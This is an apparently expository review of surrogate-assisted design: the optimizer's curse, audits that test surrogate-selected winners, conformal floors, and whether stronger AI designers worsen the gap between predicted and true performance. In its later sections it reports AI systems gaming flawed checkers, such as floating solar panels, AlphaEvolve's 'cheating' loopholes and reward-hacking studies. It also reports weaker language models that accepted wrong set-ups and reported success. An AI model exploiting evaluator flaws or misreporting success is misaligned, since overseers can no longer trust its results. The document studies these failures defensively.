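*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* varies the thickness of three layers in a power module and the choice of ceramic, seeking designs with little warping, low stress in the ceramic and low strain in the solder. The surrogate models were trained on 48 finite-element simulations, and each optimizer then queried them 20,000 times per run. The two better optimizers often settled on designs with at least one thickness within 1% of its limit, where there was little training data. This was true of 82% of the designs from one and 69% from the other. The study found its largest errors near these limits.

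Finite-element simulations of 13 selected designs matched the surrogate's warping predictions to within 1.1%. The surrogate underestimated ceramic stress by 13% to 17% on the designs that best balanced the three aims, and by 26% on those selected for the lowest stress.

The study then ran two more rounds, each time adding the simulated designs to the training data, retraining the surrogates and searching again. The next table follows the lowest-stress design from one of the optimizers. The predictions in the table are calculated from the errors the study reports.

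| Training designs | Predicted stress (MPa) | Finite-element stress (MPa) | Disappointment (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| 61 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| 69 | 11.6 | 12.9 | 1.2 |

Retraining removed almost two thirds of the disappointment but produced no better design. The original simulations already included a design with a stress of 10.55 MPa, lower than any the searches found, although the first surrogate had predicted an even lower stress. Retraining worked better on the balanced designs, where the stress errors were between 1% and 3% after one round.

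Retraining makes a surrogate match the reference simulator more closely, including the simulator's mistakes. The study's stress calculation averages over points near the surface of the ceramic, and a change of mesh can move a whole layer of points into or out of the average. This explains the mesh-dependent shifts of about 15% mentioned earlier, which are larger than the error left after retraining. The warping predictions are accurate only relative to the finite-element model, which differs by 15% from the warping measured on a finished module.

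### Training data where the search goes

A surrogate's accuracy can depend more on which designs it is trained on than on how many. *Aerodynamic Shape Design Space Exploration with Deep Latent Diffusion Model* (2026) compares surrogates by how well they predict the designs along an optimizer's path. A surrogate trained on 500 randomly generated shapes explained 33% of the variation among those designs, while one trained on 500 realistic shapes from a generative model explained about 96%. Many of the random shapes were physically unrealistic, so simulating them produced little useful training data.

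A general surrogate can also be adapted to a particular task. In *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design*, Yang, Gholami and colleagues (2026) introduced AeroTransformer and warned that even modest errors can mislead an optimizer. They trained the network further on 450 variants of one aircraft's wing, which cut its error in surface flow to 0.36%. A network trained on those variants alone had about six times that error.

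*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) builds this adaptation into its method, which calls for new fluid-dynamics runs when a car shape falls outside the surrogate's data. For one sedan, it used 120 such runs to retrain the surrogate before the search. The chosen design's simulated drag coefficient was 0.2541, slightly better than the predicted 0.2599. One car isn't enough to show that designs will usually do better than predicted.

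Sometimes the laws of physics show where a surrogate is wrong. In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) designed patterned metal surfaces that let some radio frequencies through and block others. The symmetry they required leaves $2^{45}$ possible patterns, about 35 trillion, and they trained the surrogate on a few thousand. Because the electric field must be continuous across the surface, the transmitted wave $T$ and the reflected wave $R$ have to satisfy $T = 1 + R$. The surrogate predicts both, so the amount by which its predictions violate this equation is a warning of error that takes little computation to obtain.

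Searching on the surrogate alone succeeded less than 10% of the time. A search that combined the warning with runs of an accurate solver succeeded more than half the time, with about a tenth of the computation needed to use the accurate solver throughout. The search added the warning and the solver runs together, so their separate contributions are unclear. The warning can miss errors, because a prediction may satisfy the equation and still be wrong about how much of the wave gets through.

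## How can the selected design be checked on a limited budget?

A team can check a single selected design by testing it with a reference evaluation. If the team will use a surrogate to choose hundreds of designs, too many to test individually, it can test a sample of the winners. About 300 tests can show that the surrogate badly overrates fewer than one winner in a hundred. Showing the same thing by testing random designs can take a thousand times as many tests if each winner is chosen from 1,000 candidates.

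### Accuracy on random designs

People often judge a surrogate by its $R^2$, the share of the variation in true values that its predictions explain. An $R^2$ of 1 is perfect, and a negative $R^2$ means that the predictions are worse than predicting the average value for every design. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that a surrogate with a nearly perfect $R^2$ can still lead to the worst possible choice, as it did for the rotor.

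A single bad prediction can make an otherwise accurate surrogate select a bad design. Suppose 500 designs are worth 100 and another 500 are worth nothing. The surrogate predicts 999 of these values exactly but gives one worthless design a score of 110. It selects that design, even though its $R^2$ is 0.995. A test on 100 random designs would have a 10% chance of including the mistake. Conversely, a surrogate that scores two designs worth 0 and 100 at 0 and 300 has an $R^2$ of −7 but selects the better one.

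Rare errors matter more in a wide search, as the docking artifacts showed. Let $p$ be the fraction of candidates that the surrogate overrates by more than some tolerance. If $N$ candidates are drawn independently, the chance that the winner is one of these is at most

$$1-(1-p)^N \;\le\; Np .$$

If every badly overrated design outscores every other design, the winner is badly overrated whenever at least one candidate is. For $N$ independent candidates, each with probability $p$ of being badly overrated, the chance of this is $1-(1-p)^N$. With $p$ = 0.1%, it is 9.5% for 100 candidates, close to $Np$, and 63% for 1,000. A surrogate that badly overrates only one random design in 1,000 can therefore select a badly overrated design in most searches over 1,000 candidates.

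But the chance can also be zero, if the overrated designs are so poor that even their inflated scores don't reach the top. We can't tell from $p$ alone which case applies.

Ma and Zhao also show that the winner's expected overestimate is at most $2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$, about 1.4 times the limit derived earlier for normal errors. Their bound holds whether or not the errors are independent, provided that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. As in the proof of the optimizer's curse, each design's error must also have mean zero, so the bound doesn't apply to a surrogate that overrates the same design every time, like the one in the example above.

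### Testing winners

Ma and Zhao's remedy is an audit that imitates the way the surrogate will be used. It has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ candidates from the source that the real search will use.
2. Score them all with the surrogate and pick the winner.
3. Run the reference evaluation on the winner only, and record a failure if its score was too high by more than the tolerance.
4. Repeat with new candidates.
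5. Calculate an upper confidence limit for the failure rate.

Each round fails with exactly the probability that a future selection will fail. If the true failure rate were $\rho$, the chance of seeing no failures in $T$ rounds would be $(1-\rho)^T$. Making this no larger than $\delta$ requires about

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\rho}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

rounds. For a failure rate of 1% and 95% confidence, that is 299 tests without a failure.

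An audit of random designs has to allow for the possibility that every badly overrated design would win. It must therefore show that $p$ is below about $\rho/N$, which takes a number of tests of order $N/\rho$. With the same confidence and no failures, the numbers are:

| Candidates per selection | Random designs to test | Winners to test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 3,000 | 299 |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 299 |
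| 1,000 | about 300,000 | 299 |

The surrogate has to be much better than the guarantee requires, or the team has to budget for more tests. A surrogate with a true failure rate of 0.5% would get through 299 rounds without a failure only 22% of the time. If one failure occurs, the team needs 473 rounds in total to support the 1% claim.

An audit saves money only when its cost is spread over many later decisions. It makes little sense for a project that will build just one design, because testing that design takes one test and reveals more about it. Ma and Zhao prove that, with noisy tests, checking whether the surrogate ranked a particular pair of designs correctly takes roughly as many tests as comparing the two designs directly.

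### Surrogates that look alike

Ma and Zhao tried the audit on three tasks for which they knew the true value of every candidate. The candidates were machine-learning models rather than physical designs, and the reference evaluation involved training each model and measuring its performance. The first task covered 1,152 settings of a method that predicts diabetes progression, and the second covered 576 settings of a method that classifies breast tumours. The third used NAS-Bench-201, a public record of 15,625 neural-network architectures and their accuracy at recognizing images.

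On the tumour task, two surrogates built with the same recipe overrated almost the same share of random candidates, 24.7% and 25.2%. But when used to pick winners from pools of 1,000 candidates, one never failed and the other always did. Checking just a few winners would have revealed this difference, whereas checking random candidates would have given nearly identical results for both surrogates.

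Testing random candidates can also lead to rejecting a safe surrogate. One cautious surrogate overrated 4.8% of random candidates, but none of its winners from pools of 100 were badly overrated. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% among winners from random tests, the rate among random candidates would have had to be below about 0.01%.

### The risk of missing a better design

The 299 tests check for disappointment. They can show that winners are about as good as their scores, but they can't rule out that the surrogate missed a better candidate. A guarantee about regret again requires a number of tests proportional to $N$. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, an audit needs on the order of $N/\rho$ tests to guarantee that the probability that the pool held a clearly better candidate is below $\rho$.

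The factor returns because regret also depends on the rejected candidates. In their proof, the surrogate gives the lowest score to half of all designs. With pools of 100 and a target of 10%, they divide this half into 250 groups, each containing 0.2% of all designs. Either every design is equally good, or one group is excellent and the rest are worthless. In the second case, a pool of 100 contains an excellent design about 18% of the time, but its low surrogate score keeps it from being selected. The selected designs look the same in both cases, so only tests of rejected designs can distinguish them, and nothing indicates which group to test.

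Their audit for regret tests two designs per round, the winner of a pool of $N$ designs and one fresh random candidate. It records how often the fresh candidate beats the winner by more than a tolerance, then multiplies the upper confidence limit for that rate by $N$. With pools of 100, showing that the result is at most 10% with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 rounds, or 5,990 tests.

Ma and Zhao call this a floor, but their proof shows only that at least about 113 tests are needed in this case. The proof establishes how the required number of tests grows, and a better audit might need far fewer than 5,990.

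The audit can also reject a perfect surrogate. If there are no ties and the tolerance is zero, a fresh candidate beats the best of 99 others one time in 100, and multiplying by 100 gives a useless limit of 100%. A larger tolerance helps, but on one artificial problem with several nearly equal peaks, the limit stayed at about 73% even for a perfect surrogate.

The rate at which a fresh candidate beats the winner is still a useful warning sign. Ma and Zhao measured the regret of 432 surrogates, which is how far their selections from pools of 100 fell short of the best candidate. Measured over 120 rounds, the rate had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with regret. For $R^2$, the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 on the two configuration tasks but only 0.33 to 0.38 on the architectures. The audit has some advantage over $R^2$ by construction, because it measures nearly the same thing as regret.

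### Predictions may propose, but only tests may certify

Many search programs use a surrogate's predictions as extra training data, and some treat them as measurements. Ma and Zhao propose a rule for such searches. Predictions may influence which designs to try and may be used freely for training, but only reference evaluations may support a conclusion, such as that a design can be ruled out, that the search can stop, or that the selected design performs at a certain level.

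If a search follows this rule and uses confidence intervals that hold for all candidates at once, its certified conclusions are all correct with probability at least $1-\delta$, however bad the surrogate is. A bad surrogate can still waste tests.

Suppose a program breaks the rule by recording the surrogate's predictions as measurements. Design A is worth 0 and design B is worth 10, but the surrogate predicts the reverse. In each round, the program records one prediction for each design. The averages stay at 10 for A and 0 for B, while the margins of error shrink as the records accumulate. If the margin after $k$ rounds is $10/\sqrt{k}$, the two intervals no longer overlap by the fifth round, and the program certifies A without having tested either design. The same thing can happen if a robotics team counts simulated trials as real ones.

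In a search over the 1,152 diabetes configurations, proposals from a good surrogate reached a target quality after 94 real evaluations, while random proposals took 204. Proposals from a deliberately biased surrogate were worse than random ones for most of the search, but the recommendations were still based on real results. When Ma and Zhao accepted the biased surrogate's choice without testing it, that choice had a predicted score of 0.43 and a true score of 0.34.

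These recommendations came from searches of 340 evaluations, with no guarantee that they were close to the best. When each evaluation had random noise, it took an average of 480,555 evaluations, or over 400 per configuration on the list, to certify that a configuration's score was below the best by no more than 5% of the range of scores. All ten runs gave a correct certificate, but hardly any laboratory could run that many evaluations on physical designs.

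### What a surrogate can save

If the goal is to certify the best design on a fixed list and the designs share no known structure, predictions can't remove the need to test each one. Predictions can reduce the number of tests if any sufficiently good design will do and new candidates take very little effort to generate.

Ma and Zhao use the audit to set a performance floor. In their experiments, they test the winner from each of 120 pools of 100 candidates and take the twelfth-lowest result as the floor. With 95% confidence, at most 20% of future winners will fall below it. The guarantee holds for any surrogate, because a bad one only lowers the floor.

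On the architecture task, finding a design in the top 1% by random drawing takes about 100 tests. When Ma and Zhao tested only the surrogate's winners, about a quarter of them were in the top 1%, so each good design took about four tests. This is a 25-fold saving, and on the diabetes task it was 33-fold. Neither figure includes the 200 training evaluations and the 120 audit tests. Including them, the saving on the architecture task depends on how many good designs the project needs:

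| Good designs needed | Tests per good design | Saving over random drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.8 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23-fold |

The comparison with random drawing favors the surrogate, because a search that learned from real tests alone would also do better than random, as Ma and Zhao acknowledge. But the table is too pessimistic in counting the audit only as overhead, because at the same success rate the 120 audited winners would include about 30 designs in the top 1%.

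A team also has to decide which designs to evaluate when training the surrogate. On an artificial problem with 12,000 candidates, Ma and Zhao reached the 10% guarantee on regret at the lowest total cost with 600 training evaluations when they chose designs at random, and with 1,800 when they kept choosing the designs with the highest predictions. Choosing by prediction concentrated the evaluations in a few promising regions, which left too little data about the other regions to rule them out.

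In one experiment, a surrogate was accurate apart from some overestimates. Testing its highest predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while random corrections had not restored it after 6,400. The harmful errors were near the top of the ranking because all the errors were overestimates.

### Lower bounds for individual designs

*Conformal prediction* can attach a floor to each design's score. The team measures how much the surrogate overestimated each of a set of designs not used for training, then finds the overestimate that, say, 90% of them don't exceed. Subtracting this from a new design's score gives a floor that the design's measured value will meet at least 90% of the time, provided the new design is a random draw from the same source.

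Optimized designs don't meet that condition. In an artificial test in *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Choi, 2026), floors meant to hold 90% of the time held for only 41.6% of the designs that an aggressive search proposed. Choi's correction gives more weight to calibration designs that the search would be more likely to propose. The corrected floors held 99% of the time, but they certified only 16.7% of the proposals as meeting the target, when about 41% met it.

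The theoretical guarantee requires the exact weights. In the test, Choi supplied the correct setting for them, because estimating it from the data made most floors too low to be useful. Choi also warns that the guarantee applies to a fresh proposal, not to a design chosen because its floor was high enough.

Ma and Zhao compared ordinary conformal floors with their audit, using 120 tests for each and allowing 20% of designs to fall below the floor. On random candidates, the conformal floors failed 12% to 23% of the time, about as intended. On winners from pools of 100, they failed 99% of the time in the worst of 16 settings. The audit's floors never failed for more than 15% of winners.

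Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, adapt conformal prediction to designs chosen by a known rule, such as taking the top ten. They calibrate only on tested designs that the rule would also have selected in the chosen design's place. This restores the guarantee if the calibration designs and the candidates come from the same source. Ma and Zhao recommend this method over their own one-sided guarantee when that condition holds.

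However, the method can require many calibration tests. A useful 90% floor requires at least nine calibration designs that the selection rule would have chosen. If the rule picks one winner from 1,000, very few random designs score high enough, so a team would typically have to test several thousand to find nine that do.

### Choosing between design algorithms

Before it has any designs to test, a team often has to choose a search method, which may include deciding how far the search can stray from the training data. In *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, Fannjiang and Park (2025) make this choice using measured designs held out from training.

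The team lists the search methods and settings it is considering and defines success, for instance as an average measured value above 0.5. Each option generates $N$ designs $x_i$, and the surrogate gives them scores $s(x_i)$. The average score is probably too high, so the method corrects it with $n$ held-out designs $z_j$ whose measured values are $y_j$:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\,\big(y_j-s(z_j)\big).$$

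The weight $w_j$ is the probability that the option would generate design $z_j$, divided by the probability that the source of the held-out data would generate it. Errors on designs typical of the option therefore count more.

Suppose the scores average 1.4 and the weighted errors average −0.6. The corrected estimate is 0.8, and if its standard error is 0.08, it is 3.75 standard errors above the required 0.5. A failing option would produce a result this good less than once in 10,000 times (*p* < 0.0001). With 101 options and a 10% limit on the chance of approving any failing option, each *p*-value must be below 0.1/101, or about 0.001, so this option passes. With a standard error of 0.12, the *p*-value would be 0.006 and the option would not pass.

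If an option's designs are very different from the held-out ones, a few held-out designs get most of the weight and the standard error becomes large. The method may then approve nothing, even if some options would succeed.

Fannjiang and Park tested the method on the protein GB1, for which other researchers had measured all 160,000 variants at four positions. The 101 options differed in how strongly they favored high predictions. The method approved a failing option in fewer than 10% of trials, within its guaranteed limit. For most success thresholds, a comparison method that treated predictions as measurements approved at least one failing option in every trial, although its surrogate had twice as much training data.

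The guarantee requires exact weights, which were available for GB1 because the probabilities of generating each protein were known. In a second experiment, on RNA molecules, Fannjiang and Park had to estimate the weights for 78 combinations of search algorithms, settings and surrogates. The error rate then exceeded 10% for all but the easiest success thresholds. When the method approved an option that failed, the option usually missed the threshold by only a little. The method also still made far fewer errors than relying on predictions alone.

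The guarantee covers the average quality of the designs an option generates, or the share of them above some quality level. If the team then builds the highest-scoring design, that design has been selected again and needs its own check.

### When a guarantee no longer applies

An audit applies to one trained surrogate, one source of candidates and one reference evaluation. Retraining with the same recipe can turn a safe surrogate into an unsafe one, as the two surrogates on the tumour task show. The team therefore has to repeat the audit with new tests, because the surrogate's own predictions can't show that it is still safe.

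The guarantee also stops applying when the source of candidates changes, though the failure rate can rise gradually. After an audit that allowed 20% of winners to fall below the floor, Ma and Zhao mixed increasing numbers of weak architectures into the pools. The failure rate first exceeded 20% when the mixture differed from the original source by about a fifth, and at twice that difference the worst surrogate failed 27% of the time. New audits of 120 tests restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. The theoretical limit on the failure rate was too loose to be useful, since it was already 100% at the smallest change they tried.

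This is a serious restriction for searches that use feedback, since each round of scores changes which candidates come next. The team can work around it by restarting the search many times and testing only the final design from each run, so that each complete search counts as one round of the audit. The number of tests stays the same, but the team has to run 299 full searches.

The reference evaluation can also be wrong. Ma and Zhao show that if its errors are random and average zero, lowering the floor somewhat is enough to allow for them. For the 120-test audit, lowering the floor by about 2.4 times the size of the noise keeps the share of winners below it to at most 25%. Lowering the floor does not work if the reference evaluation is consistently wrong.

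Ma and Zhao describe an autonomous materials laboratory that used predictions of which crystals would be stable and reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. Other researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known. An audit that relied on the laboratory's own identifications would have counted those mistakes as successes, no matter how many compounds it tested.

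## Does a more capable AI designer make the problem worse?

If an AI designer searches the same simulator harder, the designs it chooses should fall further short of their simulated performance, although they may still be better than a weaker designer's. A designer that knows more about how real designs behave, and chooses accordingly, can reduce this shortfall. Few direct measurements of AI designers exist so far, and their results are mixed.

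### Three kinds of capability

A more capable designer may try more candidates, make better use of their scores, or know more about the real world. Splitting the winner's score into merit and error shows why knowledge has a different effect from the other two. In the table, true values and simulator errors again each have a standard deviation of 1. The designer in the last row also has its own estimate of each candidate, with independent errors as large as the simulator's, and picks the candidate with the highest average of estimate and simulator score.

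| What the designer does | Simulated score of its choice | True value | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries 1,000 candidates | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Tries a million candidates | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Uses feedback to settle 100 yes-or-no choices | 11.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Tries 1,000 candidates and uses its own knowledge | 3.97 | 2.65 | 1.32 |

More candidates and better use of feedback leave the share of error at one half, so merit and disappointment grow together. Knowledge cuts the share of error to a third. A designer with this knowledge and a million candidates would have a disappointment of 1.99, which is still less than that of the first designer in the table. So greater capability overall could move disappointment in either direction. (These figures assume well-behaved errors. With heavy-tailed errors, searching harder can make the design itself worse.)

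Knowledge helps only if the designer acts on it. The designer in the last row does this by sometimes passing over the candidate with the highest simulated score. If its instructions or training reward only the simulated score, it will submit the top-scoring candidate regardless of what it knows.

*AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) gives an example in which knowledge seems to have replaced search. A language-model agent redesigned a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the stent's computer model but could run only fifteen simulations. It lowered the strain objective by a third, for $19 of language-model calls. Tosca, an industrial shape optimizer, lowered it by only a tenth from the same starting design.

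A short search also tends to select a design whose score is less inflated by error. Among equally good candidates with independent errors, the highest-scoring of fifteen has an expected error of $1.74\sigma$, compared with $3.24\sigma$ for the highest-scoring of a thousand. This comparison is rough because the agent learned from each result. The stent's improvement was also about ten times larger than the noise from rebuilding the model, which rules out noise as the explanation but not model error.

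In the same study, a person still had to write the simulation set-up because weaker language models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. In that respect, the weaker models were more dangerous designers. The wing-design agents' first recommendations were valid more often than the optimizers', which may be another case where knowledge helped.

### Selecting an error and exploiting a flaw

In the table, errors help a candidate win by luck, because the designer doesn't know which scores are too high. A designer that knows of a flaw in the simulator can exploit it deliberately, and then the number of candidates hardly matters. If one design in a million triggers the flaw, a search of a thousand random candidates has a 0.1% chance of including one, while an informed designer needs only one attempt.

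Shrinking the scores doesn't protect against this. The correction is right on average only if the search chooses its candidates using nothing but earlier scores, and a designer that knows the simulator's errors can use that knowledge too. Suppose it knows of a family of designs that the simulator overrates by 5 points, and draws all thousand candidates from that family. The top score then averages 9.58. An evaluator who hasn't noticed the overrating halves this to 4.79, but the true value of the top-scoring design averages 2.29.

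A search can also exploit a flaw in the simulator that the designer doesn't know about, because it keeps whatever raises the score. The finished design may look the same whether or not the designer knew about the flaw.

A designer can't seriously exploit a surrogate's errors if those errors are small everywhere the designer explores. *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026) trains a generator of laser pulses against a surrogate of a simulation code called LILAC, and names exploitation of the surrogate's errors as the main risk. It shows that the surrogate's estimate of how far a pulse misses its target differs from LILAC's by no more than the surrogate's error on that pulse.

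Similar reasoning works for choosing the best of a list. If no score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, then for the winner $w$ and the truly best design $b$,

$$v_w \;\ge\; s_w - \varepsilon \;\ge\; s_b - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v_b - 2\varepsilon .$$

Disappointment is then at most $\varepsilon$ and regret at most $2\varepsilon$, however capable the designer is. A small average error does not guarantee these bounds. In practice, a more capable designer can reach regions where nobody has checked the error.

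### Solar panels that floated

Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) give a clear example in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*. They looked for three-dimensional arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy over a day than a flat panel on the same roof. A language model wrote programs that generate the panels' geometry, a simulator traced the sunlight and computed the day's energy, and the language model revised the programs to increase the computed energy.

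The first search found structures about four times as efficient as a flat panel, but they included panels floating in mid-air, which let light pass underneath. Brenner and colleagues had a coding agent add a check that starts from the panels on the ground and follows shared corners from panel to panel. The scoring program then penalized any structure with panels that the check didn't reach.

The next search found a different flaw in the simulator, producing slivers less than a millimetre wide and stacks of overlapping panels. The simulator tests for shadows at separate points with limited numerical precision, so it did not register these panels as solid. It let light pass through one panel undimmed and counted the same light again on the next.

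After another round of patches, the searches produced valid designs with much smaller gains. The baseline was an open cube that researchers designed in 2012, with five times as much panel area as the roof it covers. The best new design with the same panel area collected 2.9% more energy. Another collected 89% as much with 40% less panel area. A search that allowed panel area up to twenty times the roof area found a structure that collected slightly less than the best design under the fivefold limit, so that search had evidently missed the best design even as measured by simulated performance.

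All these results come from the patched simulator and cover a single June day with direct sunlight only. They don't show that the patches removed every flaw. The second flaw became apparent only after the first patch had removed the advantage of floating panels, and a stronger search might find a third.

Capability also helped repair the simulator. The coding agent identified the floating panels and proposed the check for them, and it had earlier found small errors in the original optics code. A human expert examined the designs alongside it. Before trusting a strong AI designer's designs, it seems sensible to use the designer in this way to find where the simulator fails.

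### Loose and strict checkers in mathematics

Searches for mathematical objects have the same problem, even though they involve no physics. In Google's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and the system keeps the versions that score well. The program is usually a search method with a fixed time limit, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of candidates. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 of them and matched it for 36.

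Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system found loopholes in the problem's set-up instead of real solutions. Some loopholes came from checkers that tested a condition only at a finite set of points when it should hold everywhere. A function that must never be negative can then dip below zero between those points. Other loopholes came from scoring that relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

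AlphaEvolve also tends to solve exactly the problem the score defines. In one experiment, the task was to tile a square grid of any size with as few rectangles as possible, subject to a condition on the gaps. Programs were scored only on grids whose side length is a perfect square. The resulting program was optimal for those grids and inconsistent for the rest. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to three further problems, says that mathematicians must still design scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

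A checker can avoid flattering errors if it is built to err on the low side. If no score exceeds the true value, the winner can't disappoint, however strong the search. Its regret also has a limit:

$$v_b - v_w \;\le\; v_b - s_w \;\le\; v_b - s_b .$$

The right-hand side is how much the checker underrates the truly best design. A stricter checker therefore lowers the risk of false successes but raises the risk of missing real ones.

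Georgiev and colleagues used such a checker to look for the largest solid that can pass through a corridor with two turns in different planes. AlphaEvolve proposes a path, and the checker starts with a solid that fills the corridor and removes every part that would leave the corridor along that path. They report a volume of at least 1.81, which they estimate to be 1.84, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

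*New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem* (2026) reran the checker on the same path. The checker certified a volume of only 1.770 with coarse tolerances, and 1.818 with tight tolerances on the same grid. Coarse tolerances make the checker remove more of the solid than necessary, so they would have hidden almost the whole improvement but couldn't have produced a false record.

A surprising score is sometimes correct. In another experiment, Georgiev and colleagues expected AlphaEvolve to confirm their description of which constants make a certain inequality true, but it kept finding a slightly larger region. Their description was wrong because their analysis had ignored a condition on the problem. Another mathematician later proved the inequalities they conjectured from the new results.

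Stronger language models generally searched better, but not always at lower cost. On one simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for less money. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. The experiments didn't compare how often each model found loopholes.

### From learned rewards to fixed simulators

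Researchers who train AI systems by reward had already studied what happens when a system optimizes the wrong measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in 2022 that more capable agents scored higher on a flawed reward but lower on the true one. In the experiments mentioned earlier, also from 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that heavy optimization against a reward model eventually made a language model's outputs worse.

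In later work on the cause, Kwa and colleagues came to suspect heavy tails less than errors that depend on the type of output. Flynn instead changed the setting to genetic circuits, where the simulators are fixed programs and the design space is small enough to score completely. This makes it possible to calculate the regret of the simulator's top-scoring design before any search begins.

### Regret in genetic circuits

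Flynn used five published libraries of measured gates, for three kinds of microbe. Each design is a circuit of three or four gates from one library, arranged in one of two layouts, which gives 21,362 combinations. The low-compute simulator predicts each gate's average output from a fitted curve. A circuit's score is based on how far its weakest "on" output lies above its strongest "off" output.

The fuller reference models measure how cleanly individual cells switch, how much the circuit slows growth, and how quickly it responds. For each library, layout, circuit size and reference measure, Flynn calculated the regret of the design that scored best on the simpler model. Dividing this regret by the difference between the best and worst designs' reference values gives a *normalized regret*, which is 0 for the best available design and 1 for the worst.

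Normalized regret averaged 0.369 over 72 such comparisons. It was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and exactly zero in only six. The results depended heavily on the reference measure.

| Reference measure | Median normalized regret | Designs that the median choice beats |
|---|---|---|
| Switching quality in single cells | 0.195 | 93% |
| Separation of "on" and "off" cells | 0.241 | 94% |
| Growth | 0.467 | 55% |

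Choosing designs by the simpler simulator's score was hardly better for growth than choosing at random, which would give a design that beats half the others on average. This is expected, because the simpler simulator leaves out growth entirely. In the yeast library, mean regret was 0.113 for switching quality and 0.801 for growth.

Stricter checking doesn't fix this. A program can verify that a circuit's layout computes the right logical function, but every valid choice of gates passes that test. Picking among them at random gives an expected regret of about 0.54, so the low-compute simulator is still useful on average.

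The exact figures are uncertain. Flynn counted each set of gates once, in a fixed order, although order can change how a circuit performs. When the study scored every order in eight comparisons, regret stayed positive in all of them but changed by 0.273 on average. In the worst case, it fell from 0.999 to 0.123. More importantly, the reference scores are themselves predictions, because no laboratory tested a whole circuit.

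### More search and a stronger model

Flynn then used language models to propose circuits. In iterative refinement, the model receives the low-compute scores of its previous designs and revises those designs. Evolutionary search also returns these scores to the model, over several generations. In *best-of-n*, the model proposes designs without receiving any scores, and a program keeps the design with the highest such score. The table gives normalized regret at the lowest and highest amounts of search.

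| Method | Least search | Most search |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement, 1 to 5 rounds | 0.602 | 0.742 |
| Evolutionary search, 1 to 4 generations | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| Best-of-n, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.901 | 0.782 |
| Best-of-n, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.880 | 0.885 |

Regret rose under refinement, where the scores went back to the model, but didn't rise consistently under best-of-n. Best-of-n's regret started higher than refinement's ended, so these results don't show that best-of-n is safer. With Opus, best-of-n's regret started as high as that of the design the simulator scored highest, so it had no room to rise. Each point comes from only nine or ten runs, and the 95% intervals for one and five rounds of refinement overlap.

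Opus 4.5 is the more capable of these two Anthropic language models. Across 44 paired comparisons at the highest amount of search, its regret was 0.053 higher than Haiku's (95% interval 0.001 to 0.105). Its simulator score was also 0.060 higher, and it found the exact design that scored highest in the simulator in 86% of runs, compared with 60% for Haiku.

The gap in regret is small, and its interval barely excludes zero. Flynn also didn't adjust for the number of comparisons in the study. I would treat the gap as weak evidence for an effect that theory already predicts. The results for a third model, Sonnet 4.5, don't clarify whether the effect is real, because about 80% of its proposals were cut off before they were complete.

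In a more informative control experiment, Flynn judged one set of proposals for a yeast circuit, all selected by the same score from a low-compute simulator, against two reference measures. The design with the highest simulated score was poor for growth, with a regret of 0.771, but was the best possible design for separating "on" from "off" cells. As search increased, regret on growth rose from 0.558 to 0.674, while regret on separation fell from 0.313 to 0.199.

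Both halves of this control used the same simulator. It was accurate in one half only in the sense that the design it scored highest was the right one for that measure. The result fits the rule that, on a fixed list of designs, a stronger search gets closer to the top-scoring design, so it does harm when that design is worse than the one a weaker search would have returned.

Weak search isn't reliably safe either. Flynn also ran two conventional search algorithms on the simulated score in 16 settings and judged the resulting designs by growth. Their regret was between 0.8 and 3.3 times that of the design with the highest simulated score. In seven settings, they were clearly no better than that design, so a perfect search, which would have returned it, would have done at least as well.

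### Which remedies worked

The most successful simple remedy used 34% of the budget for reference evaluations of the designs with the best quick scores, then picked the one with the best reference score. On average, its regret was 0.016 above the lowest achievable at the same budget, compared with 0.305 above for choosing by quick score alone. It did better than choosing by quick score alone in 330 of 360 comparisons.

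Using only the reference gave an average excess of 0.034. The re-scoring rule beat this in 161 comparisons, tied in 37 and lost in 162, so its advantage comes from avoiding large losses. Flynn chose the 34% figure using the same data used to test it. No comparison involved more than 4,845 designs. In a much larger space, the good designs might rank too low initially for re-scoring to reach them.

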